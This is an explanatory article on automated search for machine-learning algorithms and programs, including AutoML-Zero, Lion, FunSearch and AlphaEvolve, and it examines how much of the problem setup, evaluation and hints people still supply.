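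The evaluator runs Setup once, then alternates between Predict and Learn on the training examples, and then runs only Predict on validation examples. Real and colleagues made this fast by using very small tasks. Each task is to distinguish two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, using images that a random matrix has compressed from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. A program's score is its median result over the chosen tasks.

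The population starts with empty programs. In each cycle, the search picks ten programs at random, copies the best one and usually changes the copy. Each change adds or removes an instruction, replaces all the instructions in one function with random ones, or alters a single argument. The search then adds the new program to the population and drops the oldest one.

Real and colleagues had to simplify the problem to compare evolution with random search, because random search would have found nothing in the full space. They used linear regression with eight inputs, allowed only the necessary operations, and fixed each function at the length of a known solution. Even then, only one random program in 10 million did better than a hand-written regressor, and evolution was five times as efficient as random search. Good programs for such simple problems could be as rare as one in a trillion, and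 the rarer they were, the greater evolution's advantage. When the data came from a small neural network instead, random search failed completely, while evolution found a two-layer network along with working code for backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients.

The full search gave Predict and Learn 58 operations and used 10,000 parallel processes. In 13 of 20 experiments, it found a program that beat a two-layer neural network on pairs of classes kept out of the search. The best program reached 84.06% accuracy on full-size images after tuning, against 82.22% for the two-layer network and 77.65% for logistic regression, both tuned with as much computation as the evolved program had received in total. It used several known techniques, including noise added to the input, normalised gradients and a form of weight averaging. Removing the weight averaging lowered accuracy by 4.11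 percentage points.

AutoML-Zero's result is impressive for a search that started from empty programs, but it is far below what people had already built. Yang and colleagues' random DARTS networks averaged 97% on all ten classes, a harder task than telling two apart. The AutoML-Zero space could not express convolution or batch normalisation, which the best image networks relied on. Real and Liang later helped to build another search over a similar kind of program, and it produced Lion.

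### Primer and einspace

*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) searched for a Transformer that takes less compute to train. Each candidate was a program for the repeated block of a language model, built from basic functions in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. A program could include self-attention only by building it from smaller operations. Among random programs as long as the Transformer's, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. *Primer* therefore filled the initial population with copies of the Transformer, divided into subprograms for self-attention, normalisation and other familiar parts. In small trials, searches that started from random programs made no progress.

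Each candidate had the same training budget and was scored by its perplexity on a standard set of English text. A slower design could therefore beat a faster one if it learned enough from each step to make up for taking fewer steps. So and colleagues stopped weak candidates early, which cut the average test to 1.1 hours and let them try about 25,000 candidates.

Most of Primer's improvement came from two changes. The first squares the output of ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, giving max(0, x)². The second adds a small convolution inside self-attention to mix information from three neighbouring positions. A Primer model with 537 million parameters matched Google's original T5 Transformer with 4.2 times less computation.

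But much of that saving was available without the search. A version of T5 with improvements from earlier papers needed 3.4 times less computation than the original to reach the same quality, and Primer needed only about 1.2 times less than the improved T5. With longer training, Primer's advantage over the improved T5 rose to a factor of two. NVIDIA later used squared ReLU in its Nemotron-4 language models.

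Einspace, which Ericsson and colleagues introduced in 2024, generates networks from a grammar with rules for splitting data into branches, rearranging it, computing with it and joining the branches again. The grammar leaves out operations that would not fit, such as adding two arrays of different shapes, so that random networks do not fail for trivial reasons. The search varies a network by regenerating a randomly chosen part of it. The space includes ordinary convolutional networks and Transformers. According to Woehrle and colleagues, einspace searches found good classifiers for images and other data from random starts, and improved on established networks when started from them.

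The original einspace grammar did not work for predicting text one word at a time. Training presents a whole passage at once, so a network has to ignore the words that come after its current position. Many valid einspace networks would read the next word directly and score well without learning to predict it. Woehrle and colleagues changed the grammar to track which numbers contain information about later words, with a separate rule for each operation. Their searches then found capable small language models from random starts, a result they present as a proof of concept. People still chose the input and output layers, and they also noticed the missing requirement and wrote it into the grammar.

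### Lion

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) searched for a better optimiser for training neural networks. Each candidate is a function that takes the weights, the gradient, the learning rate and two stored variables, and returns a change to the weights and new values for the two variables. It can have any number of statements and use any of about 45 mathematical functions.

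The search started from AdamW, the standard optimiser for most large networks. Each mutation inserted a random statement, deleted one, or changed one argument. The search kept statements that had no effect, because a later mutation might use them. Chen and colleagues scored programs by using them to train very small image and language models, which took up to 20 minutes on one TPU, Google's machine-learning chip. Before running a program, their software checked it for errors and looked up whether an equivalent one already had a score. By the end of a run, the lookup found a match about 89% of the time, so a search that generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs had to train models for only 20,000 to 30,000 of them.

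The best of more than two million random programs, tested on a task that needed little computation, was still much worse than AdamW. Chen and colleagues also compared evolution with random search and with tuning AdamW's constants, and evolution clearly beat both even though each alternative had four times as much computation. Tuning is the more informative baseline because it also starts from AdamW, so evolution's gain cannot come from that starting point alone.

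The search scored programs on small tasks, but the intended uses were more than 10,000 times larger. In many runs, programs kept improving on the small tasks while getting worse on larger ones. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times larger, and dropped those that failed to beat the baseline. The whole search took about 3,000 TPU-days.

The selected program had 21 statements. Automatic removal of those with no effect left 12, and Chen and colleagues reduced these to six. They deleted an arcsine and a clipping step after finding that neither affected quality. They also noticed that three statements together divided a number m by √(m²), which just gives its sign. With g for the gradient, m for the momentum (a running average of gradients), w for the weights, η for the learning rate and λ for the strength of weight decay, the result is

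c = 0.9m + 0.1g

w ← w − η[sign(c) + λw]

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

The value 0.99 also depends on a human decision. The raw program updates its momentum in two steps, with constants of 0.9 and 1.109, whose product is about 0.998. Chen and colleagues round the constants to about 0.9 and 1.1, whose product is 0.99. By the usual rule of thumb, an average with constant β covers about 1/(1 − β) steps, so the raw program's average covers around 500 steps and Lion's covers 100.

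Lion raised the ImageNet accuracy of one image Transformer from 75.48% with AdamW to 77.44%. The gain fell to 0.65 points with strong data augmentation, and for ResNet-50 it was 0.11 points. Lion lowered the perplexity of language models with 110 to 731 million parameters, but made no difference for models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion, which Chen and colleagues trained on a much larger dataset. Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average instead of two.

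Some evidence suggests that the wider space was necessary. Earlier searches used fixed inputs and short formulas, and could not change how an optimiser tracks momentum. Two optimisers from those searches, PowerSign and AddSign, reached 78.95% and 78.50% in a test where AdamW reached 80.12% and Lion 80.77%. Lion also fell below AdamW when a single constant replaced 0.9 and 0.99, so the change to momentum tracking that the narrower spaces excluded seems to matter. However, the searches also differed in other ways, including the tasks they used for scoring.

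Google has used Lion in the model that predicts clicks on its search advertisements. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that the abrupt jumps of the sign function can prevent some models from converging, and that RLion, a refined version, replaces it with the smoother arctangent. An evolutionary search in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) also found sign-based updates, but kept some terms from Adam that Lion drops. That search scored optimisers on training runs of 500 steps, so its result may not hold for longer training.

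### What people still supplied

Evolution made a difference in AutoML-Zero and Lion, unlike search strategies in the DARTS space, but it needed a good deal of engineering. Real and colleagues added four improvements to a basic evolutionary search one at a time, with 30 runs at each stage. The basic version never beat a plain neural network, and neither did a version that let parallel populations exchange programs. Reusing the scores of equivalent programs raised the success rate to 13%, adding tasks with handwritten digits raised it to 27%, and stopping weak programs early raised it to 53%. These last three changes either reduced the computation needed for scoring or made the scoring tasks more varied, so much of the progress came from the evaluator even in a sparse space.

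So and colleagues argue that a seed program introduces human bias through the starting point but leaves the search space open. The seed does not limit what the search could reach in principle, but with 25,000 trials the search is likely to stay near it, and Primer is still recognisably a Transformer. Lion likewise keeps AdamW's inputs and weight decay, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their space favours algorithms similar to existing ones. Primer and Lion improved on the leading human designs they started from, whereas AutoML-Zero, which started from empty programs, mostly rediscovered known techniques.

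People also had to work out which parts of the results were useful. Primer's full program multiplied some values by −1.12, which had no meaningful effect, and shared some weights in a way that usually hurt performance. The simpler version that So and colleagues recommended kept only the two main changes. Some AutoML-Zero programs set their learning rate to the length of a particular vector, which happened to work well on the small tasks but could fail badly on larger images. Real and colleagues found such lines by reading the code and replaced them with tunable constants.

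## What do people still write in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve replace the random edits of AutoML-Zero and Lion with edits from a language model. A person still writes the files that each run starts from, and the contents of those files vary a good deal between problems.

### FunSearch on the cap set problem

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of vectors, here lists of n digits that are each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. Geometrically, this means no three lie on a line. For n = 2, the vectors are the nine points of a 3×3 grid. The points 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set, and any fifth point would complete a line. For example, 02 lies on a line with 00 and 01.

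The problem is to find the largest cap set for each n. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to n = 6, where it is 112. For n = 8 there are 6,561 vectors, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate the size of the search space at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰. Before their work, the largest known cap set for n = 8 had 496 members.

The FunSearch file for the cap set problem contains four short functions. One runs the whole program. The evaluator checks that the result is a cap set and returns its size, or nothing if the check fails. A third function, the skeleton, builds the set. It sorts all vectors from highest to lowest priority, then goes down the list and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. The fourth function takes one vector and returns its priority. The model rewrites only this function, and the seed version returns zero for every vector.

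Even with this empty seed, the skeleton finds fairly large cap sets. When all priorities are equal, it goes through the vectors in list order. If that is counting order, it ends up with all the vectors that contain only 0s and 1s, because any vector containing a 2 completes a line with two vectors already in the set. Without any code from the model, this gives 2ⁿ vectors, or 256 for n = 8, which is just over half the old record.

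The skeleton can build any cap set, because a priority function that returns 1 for the set's members and 0 for everything else will always rebuild it. But the skeleton makes sets that follow a simple rule easier to find, since they need only a short function, while an irregular set may need a long list. It never builds an invalid set, so every priority function that runs properly gets a meaningful score and the search can improve step by step.

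To make a prompt, FunSearch takes two earlier priority functions and labels the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1. It then adds the first line of version 2, described as an improved version of version 1, and Codey, a Google code model, fills in the rest. The prompt leaves out the skeleton and the evaluator. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that Codey makes little use of the problem's context. They regard it as a source of varied, working programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea.

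The earlier functions come from a database that FunSearch divides into separate populations, or islands. For each prompt it picks an island at random, groups the island's programs by their scores, and chooses group i with probability

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

where sᵢ is the group's score and T, the temperature, controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. At T = 10, a group that scores 20 points more than another is about seven times as likely to be chosen, and at T = 5 about 55 times. The temperature falls as the island fills with programs, then jumps back up. Within a group, shorter programs have a better chance. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the half of the islands with the weakest best programs and restarts each one with the best program from a surviving island. All this machinery stays the same from problem to problem, so a user has no need to write it.

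FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors for n = 8, though only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. Google DeepMind (2023) announced FunSearch's results as the first discoveries made with language models on open problems in the mathematical sciences. The winning function gave different priorities to vectors whose digits matched at mirrored positions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues worked out an explicit description of the set as four groups of 128 vectors by studying the function.

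### How people narrowed the space after the first results

In a related problem, people changed the search space after reading what FunSearch had found. The problem is to find the capacity C, the limit of cₙ^(1/n) as n grows, where cₙ is the size of the largest cap set for n digits. C is at most 2.756. Lower bounds come from admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found an admissible set with 12 positions that raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

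Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that the winning program treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. They checked the set and found that rotating the positions within any group left it unchanged. Fewer than 1% of the complete admissible sets of this size have that symmetry. They then rewrote the problem so that FunSearch searched only for symmetric sets, a far smaller space, which let them go up to 15 and then 24 positions. The bound had risen by 0.0004 before they narrowed the space, and it rose by another 0.0018 afterwards, to 2.2202.

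### What an AlphaEvolve user supplies

FunSearch works best when people can isolate one important function, write a fast evaluator, and give graded scores. AlphaEvolve relaxes the first two conditions. The user takes a working program and puts a pair of comment lines around each part that the system may change. The code between these lines is the seed program, and the rest is the skeleton. According to Novikov and colleagues, the seed has to run but can be as crude as a few functions that return constants. The user also writes the evaluator, which can return more than one score.

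People can put domain knowledge into the prompt as instructions, equations, code or whole research papers. AlphaEvolve can also have the language model suggest instructions for the prompt and evolve these alongside the programs, so the model writes some of what a person would otherwise write. The model usually replies with edits, each giving a passage from the current program and its replacement. Novikov and colleagues used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

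Users can arrange the evaluation in stages of increasing difficulty, and a program moves on only if it does well enough in the current stage. Suppose the first stage takes a minute and one program in 20 passes, while the full test takes ten hours. Scoring 1,000 programs then takes about 517 hours instead of 10,000. But the user has to choose a first stage that predicts success in the full test. A separate call to a language model can grade qualities that are hard to measure in code, such as simplicity.

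AlphaEvolve selects programs by combining islands with an idea from the MAP-Elites algorithm, which keeps the best program of each of many kinds. Extra scores can help even if the user cares about only one. Novikov and colleagues suggest that programs that do well on different scores tend to work differently and so give the model more varied examples.

Their comparison of the two systems describes typical use:

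| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that the model changes | One function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on AI chips |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Prompt | Earlier programs only | Earlier programs, background and feedback |
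| Scores | One | One or more |

AlphaEvolve needs about a thousandth as many samples as FunSearch, but the cost of a run may have fallen much less. AlphaEvolve uses larger models and longer prompts, and can use around 100 hours of computing to score a single program. FunSearch needed about two million samples for the 15-position admissible set, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that repeating such a run with an open model would cost $800 to $1,400.

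If the model can change whole files, the user doesn't have to guess which function matters, but the evaluator may need to check more. FunSearch's greedy skeleton could never build an invalid cap set. A model that can also rewrite the skeleton might return anything, so the evaluator has to detect every invalid result.

### Packing 26 circles into a square

One of AlphaEvolve's published results is small enough to set out in full. The task is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without any overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. If circle i has its centre at (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ, the problem is to

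maximise r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₆

subject to rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ for every circle, and

√((xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)²) ≥ rᵢ + rⱼ for every pair.

The first set of conditions keeps the circles inside the square, and the second keeps them from overlapping. A packing consists of 78 numbers, three for each circle, and there are 325 pairs of circles to check.

A simple packing does quite well. A 5×5 grid of circles with radius 0.1 has radii that sum to 2.5, and a 26th circle with radius 0.1 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.041, fits in the gap between four of them, for a total of 2.541. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve reached 2.6358, less than 0.1% above the previous record of 2.634. No packing can exceed 2.88. The circles' total area is at most 1, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, which gives an upper bound of √(26/π).

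Google uses the same problem in a tutorial for AlphaEvolve on its cloud platform. The seed program is a Python function that takes the number of circles and a random seed, arranges the circles in concentric rings, and returns their centres, their radii and the sum of the radii. A comment in the function states the goal. AlphaEvolve can change only this function, which sits between the two marker lines in the file.

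The evaluator has to run this function, check the conditions above and add up the radii. The seed program also returns a sum, but it is safer for the evaluator to calculate its own because the model can rewrite the program's calculation. Computers round numbers, so the person also has to decide how much overlap to tolerate.

The model writes the body of the function. It can move the rings, replace them with another pattern, or write a numerical optimiser that starts from a rough arrangement and adjusts it. The score depends only on the resulting packing, not on how neat or fast the code is, as long as it finishes within the time limit.

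A person can make this problem much easier with a hint. Once the centres are fixed, every condition on the radii is linear, so standard software can quickly find the best radii exactly. The search then only has to cover the 52 coordinates of the centres. The hint could be a sentence in the prompt or a few lines in the seed program, and it would not change the permitted packings or the score. A capable model may also find this method without the hint.

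The user must also decide what kind of program to ask for. Google's seed constructs a packing directly. For many of their mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues instead evolved search programs, each of which started from the best construction so far. The final constructions often came from a chain of these programs, in which early ones made large gains from a simple or random start and later ones made fine adjustments.

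### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the textbook method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applied twice, first to 2×2 blocks and then within them, his method multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers, which Novikov and colleagues describe as the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. They note that methods with fewer multiplications already existed, but that those methods either cannot be applied repeatedly to larger matrices or work only in arithmetic modulo 2.

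The formulation behind this result is decades old. A three-dimensional table T, here 16×16×16, records which products of entries contribute to each entry of the answer. A method with R multiplications corresponds to writing the table as a sum of R simple terms:

Tᵢⱼₖ = Σᵣ uᵣᵢ vᵣⱼ wᵣₖ, with r running from 1 to R

Finding a faster method therefore means finding such a sum with fewer terms. A sum with R = 48 terms contains 48 × 3 × 16 = 2,304 unknown complex numbers.

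Novikov and colleagues wrote the seed program as a standard gradient-based search for these numbers, with random starting values, a common optimiser, and a loss that measures the distance from the correct table. Their evaluator runs each program on several matrix sizes from many random starts. It scores the smallest R the program reaches and the share of starts that reach it, so a program can improve its score by reaching the same R more often. The evaluator also rounds the numbers to the nearest integer or half-integer to ensure the final method is exact.

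Over 15 rounds of edits, the model changed the starting values and the optimiser, added random noise in several places, and wrote new terms for the loss. One of these terms pushes the numbers towards integers and half-integers. People had asked for such values in the prompt, and the model devised the code to encourage them.

Across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 14, matched it for 38 and did worse for two. The 4×4 result came from the simple seed program. For some other sizes, Novikov and colleagues got better results by adding their own ideas to the seed, such as randomness in the evaluation function.

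### Scheduling jobs in Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve's most valuable practical result, for Google's scheduling system, Borg, came from a setup much more like FunSearch's. Borg assigns computing jobs to machines, and a poor assignment can use up a machine's processors while leaving much of its memory unused.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already used FunSearch on a simpler problem, in which items of various sizes arrive one at a time and have to go into as few equal-sized bins as possible. They wrote the code that finds the bins with enough room, and the model rewrote the function that ranks those bins. The model started from best fit, a standard rule that chooses the fullest bin that can still take the item. In a test with 100,000 items, the evolved rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for best fit.

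For Borg, people framed scheduling as the same problem with two sizes, processor time and memory. The model wrote a function that takes a job's needs and a machine's free resources and returns a score. Borg first works out which machines can run the job, so even a bad function could not send a job to a machine that lacks room for it. The search started from the rule Google already used. People built an evaluator that scored candidates using a simulator of Google's data centres and records of past workloads. They then tested the winning function on more recent workloads not used in the search.

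The winning function is short. If c is the share of a machine's free processors that the job would take and m is the share of its free memory, the score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The sum of the last two terms is smallest, at 2, when c and m are equal. The function therefore gives higher scores to machines that have plenty of room and on which the job would take similar fractions of the free processors and memory. For a job that needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory, a machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free scores −3, while one with 4 processors and 32 gigabytes free scores about −4.9. The job goes to the first machine, which leaves the second machine's memory free for a job that needs it.

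Google deployed the rule in all its data centres, and Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The model supplied one formula, but people had already reduced a complicated scheduling system to the choice of that formula, and they had the simulator and historical data to test it with.

### Human input across 67 mathematical problems

Georgiev and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. They report that people spent up to a few hours, on average, preparing each problem. They expect that a traditional computer search would usually take significantly longer to set up without existing code or prior knowledge, but they did not time one.

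Google DeepMind's *alphaevolve repository of problems* has notebooks for many of the 67 problems. These notebooks contain the prompt, the verification code and the initial program, which are most of what a person writes.

People spent much of the preparation turning a mathematical question into something a program can score. AlphaEvolve searches for examples, and a good example usually proves a bound in only one direction. For instance, a large cap set proves that the maximum is at least that large, but not that nothing larger exists. When the unknown was a function, people first had to restrict it to a form that finitely many numbers can describe. In one such problem, AlphaEvolve's answer was a step function with 600 equal intervals.

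Georgiev and colleagues also chose the kind of program to evolve. When they wanted the best construction and didn't need to understand how the program found it, they asked for programs that search for it, which gave much better results than asking for the construction directly. When they wanted a rule that works for every n, they scored each program over a range of values. For some of these problems, they showed the model the best earlier solutions only for small n, and found that this led to more general programs.

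In their experience, AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the particular problem, and a good piece of expert advice in the prompt almost always improved the result significantly. They also report getting better at writing prompts with practice. These are impressions from many runs, not a controlled comparison between experts and other users.

The clearest example involves Nikodym sets. A plane whose coordinates come from a number system with only q elements has q² points. A Nikodym set is a collection of these points such that every point in the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the collection. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. When q is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) points.

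Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only on the order of q log q points, while the known construction leaves out on the order of q^(3/2). Ignoring constant factors, for q = 10,201 (101²) these are about 94,000 and 1.03 million points, so the known construction leaves out about 11 times as many. When Georgiev and colleagues repeated the experiment and told AlphaEvolve what size was possible, it immediately found sets that left out a small constant times q^(3/2) points, and eventually found several different constructions that matched the known size.

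The hint revealed only that something much better existed, not how to find it. It may have led the model to drop an approach that could never reach it, or to recall published work on the subject. The improvement might also be partly chance, since runs differ and Georgiev and colleagues describe only this one comparison. Nobody can confidently give such a hint for an unsolved problem, because nobody knows what size is attainable.

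AlphaEvolve did not always need this kind of help. For Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, it found four-dimensional constructions very close to the best published ones without being given the paper that describes them. That paper may have been in the model's training data. In other cases, people did important work after the run. AlphaEvolve's first three-dimensional Nikodym sets were too complicated for another Google AI system, Deep Think, to analyse easily. The researchers simplified the idea by hand, and their version improved on the best known construction.

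Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. They report that it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It always started from a simple or random construction, which suggests that detailed seed programs are not essential. However, outside mathematicians, mainly Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested most of the problems on which it made discoveries and advised on how to formulate them. The success rate therefore applies to problems that experts thought suitable, and would probably be lower for problems picked at random.

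### Who specifies what

The table compares these two systems with cell-based architecture search and AutoML-Zero. People supply everything in it except where it mentions the model.

| | Cell-based NAS | AutoML-Zero | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of a candidate | A cell with a set number of nodes and a short list of operations | Three functions built from up to 65 basic operations | One Python function with set inputs and outputs | Any code inside the marked blocks |
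| Fixed code | Macro-architecture and training protocol | The loop that runs the three functions | Skeleton around the function | Everything outside the blocks |
| Starting point | Usually random cells | Empty programs | A trivial function or a standard rule | Any working program, from crude functions to code already in use |
| Hints | None in words; expertise goes into the list of operations | None in words | Names, comments and known structure in the skeleton | Instructions, equations and papers; the model can add its own instructions |
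| Score | Accuracy on validation images | Median result on small tasks | One number from a purpose-built evaluator | One or more numbers from a purpose-built evaluator; a model can grade some qualities |
| Budget | From about 4 GPU-days for DARTS to 2,000 for NASNet | Up to 10,000 parallel processes | Around a million samples or more | Thousands of samples, with up to about 100 computing hours per candidate |

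People's role shrank most in specifying what form a candidate can take. DARTS fixed seven operations in advance, and a search could not use any others. AlphaEvolve users don't have to foresee what a solution will need. For instance, the model added noise and extra loss terms to the matrix program, though nobody had listed them as options. People can still restrict the candidates severely, as Google did when it let the model write only the scoring rule for Borg.

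People still define how candidates are scored in all four systems, and this now takes more work. Hundreds of architecture-search papers could use the same evaluator, accuracy on CIFAR-10, because they worked on the same problem. Code evolution works on many different problems, and each needs its own way of checking and scoring candidates. A packing problem needs a few lines of code, while the scheduling problem required a simulator of Google's data centres.

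Starting points and hints have grown the most. AutoML-Zero began with empty programs and had no way to use advice, whereas AlphaEvolve can start from code that Google already runs and be given a research paper on the problem. This is partly because such help now takes much less work to give. Adapting einspace to language required a new rule for each operation, but an AlphaEvolve user can often put an idea into a sentence.

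The human contribution is harder to measure in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve than in architecture search. Yang and colleagues could judge the DARTS space by training random cells from it, but there is no comparable way to draw a random program from everything AlphaEvolve could write. The model also brings knowledge from its training that neither the user nor the search supplied. The closest equivalent is to change only the search strategy while keeping the model, prompt, seed program and evaluator fixed.

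## With the problem setup held fixed, how much does the search algorithm matter?

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods to measure what the search algorithm contributes to code evolution. ShinkaEvolve is an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, whose code is not public. In the main comparison, on mathematical problems, all three methods used the same prompts, evaluators and budget, with models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family.

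### Two baselines and a $20 budget

Independent sampling sends the model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling requests 20 programs per round for ten rounds, then starts again from nothing. From the second round, each prompt includes three programs from the previous round, along with their scores. The method picks these three at random from the programs that ran without errors, regardless of score.

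ShinkaEvolve keeps several populations of programs and chooses which ones to show the model based on both high scores and variety. It has tens of settings, whereas sequential sampling has three and independent sampling has none.

Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for model calls, which was enough for 500 to 800 generations of ShinkaEvolve. Its developers' circle-packing run used 150 generations and cost about $12. The baselines used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve also used two cheaper models. Gideoni and colleagues tuned some of ShinkaEvolve's settings because it was not competitive with the baselines at its defaults.

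The nine test problems come from the AlphaEvolve paper. The kissing problem, for example, is to place as many equal spheres as possible so that all of them touch a central sphere without overlapping. The Heilbronn problem is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

| Problem | Better | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
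|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.522 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3810 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
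| Ratio of largest to smallest distance, 16 points | Lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |
| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |

AlphaEvolve's results are only a reference point, since its budget is unknown and probably much larger. Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on three. Independent sampling won on two, tied on two and lost on five. The results therefore support sequential sampling more strongly than independent sampling, which simply repeats the prompt.

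Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck could explain many of the differences. If ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling were equally good, one or the other would still win at least five of seven problems about 45% of the time. Results on nine problems can't rule out a moderate advantage for either method.

They also estimated how the baselines would do on smaller budgets, using 2,000 programs per problem from independent sampling, some of them beyond the $20 limit. If c of n programs match ShinkaEvolve's score, a random selection of k programs includes at least one of them with probability

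1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If two of the 2,000 programs are good enough, for example, 1,000 draws find at least one of them 75% of the time. By this measure, both baselines compared well with ShinkaEvolve at every budget up to $20. They were also faster, taking one to three hours per problem instead of about ten, because many of their programs can run at the same time.

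### Agent scaffolds, Kaggle competitions and heuristics

An agent scaffold is a program that answers a question by making several calls to a language model and combining the results. Gideoni and colleagues tested searches for scaffolds that solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each search chose the scaffold that did best on the 30 problems from 2024, with three attempts at each problem. Gideoni and colleagues then tested the chosen scaffolds on the problems from 2025. Accuracy fell by more than 10% for ShinkaEvolve, for an earlier system called ADAS, and for independent sampling. All three did worse than a simple hand-written scaffold that asks the model the same question several times and returns the most common answer.

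The searches had partly selected scaffolds that scored well by chance. Gideoni and colleagues' figures imply that an accuracy based on three attempts per problem has a standard deviation of roughly two points. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would then score about five points above its true accuracy. When the researchers retested the chosen scaffolds with ten attempts per problem, ShinkaEvolve's had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling. When they retested the most promising candidates before choosing one, independent sampling found a better scaffold, about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

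Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a code-evolution system designed for Kaggle, in six of ten Kaggle machine-learning competitions, and independent sampling beat it in two. Each method had 24 hours and one graphics processor per competition. Sequential sampling also beat independent sampling in seven of the ten, so seeing earlier programs evidently helped. Even the baselines needed an extra step for the model to debug its code, because first attempts almost never ran without errors.

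The last tasks came from ALE-Bench, a collection of hard optimisation problems that require programs to find good approximate solutions. Each method generated 50 programs per problem, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten problems. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve may lose time by editing parts of programs instead of rewriting them, or may pursue a poor approach for too long. An elaborate search also has little chance to learn from its results when it generates only 50 programs.

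### A wider formula for the uncertainty inequality

Gideoni and colleagues then kept the three search methods and changed one problem, the uncertainty inequality. It concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Suppose f is symmetric around zero, neither f nor f̂ is positive at zero, and both stay non-negative far from zero. Let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. The inequality puts a lower limit C on the product A(f) × A(f̂), so A(f) and A(f̂) cannot both be very small. The product for any such function is an upper bound on C, and a search looks for functions that make it small.

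AlphaEvolve's formulation, taken from an earlier mathematics paper, allows only functions of the form

f(x) = [α₀H₀(z) + α₁H₄(z) + α₂H₈(z) + α₃H₁₂(z)] · e^(−πx²), with z = √(2π) · x

Here Hₙ is the nth Hermite polynomial, a standard polynomial of degree n. Functions of this form equal their own Fourier transforms, so the product is A(f)². The factor e^(−πx²) is always positive, so the polynomial in brackets determines where f is negative. The task is to choose the coefficients α₀ to α₃ so that the polynomial's last zero crossing comes as early as possible. The formulation requires f(0) = 0, which fixes one coefficient once the others are chosen. Multiplying all four by the same positive number doesn't move the crossings, so only two numbers are free. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3521, compared with 0.3523 in the original paper.

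Gideoni and colleagues extended the sum to eight coefficients, up to H₂₈, which leaves six free numbers. Setting the last four coefficients to zero gives every function in the old space, so the best possible value can only improve or stay the same. They also rescaled the polynomials, because the leading coefficient of Hₙ is 2ⁿ, or about 268 million for H₂₈, and numbers that large cause rounding errors. Rescaling adds no new functions but makes good ones easier to find.

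With the same $20 budget, all three methods then reached 0.3482. The last crossing moved from about x = 0.593 to x = 0.590. Searching the old space had lowered the bound by 0.0002, and the new formulation lowered it by a further 0.0039, about 20 times as much. This example favours the argument, though, because any competent optimiser will find the best value when there are only two free numbers, so the old problem was unlikely to show a difference between search algorithms.

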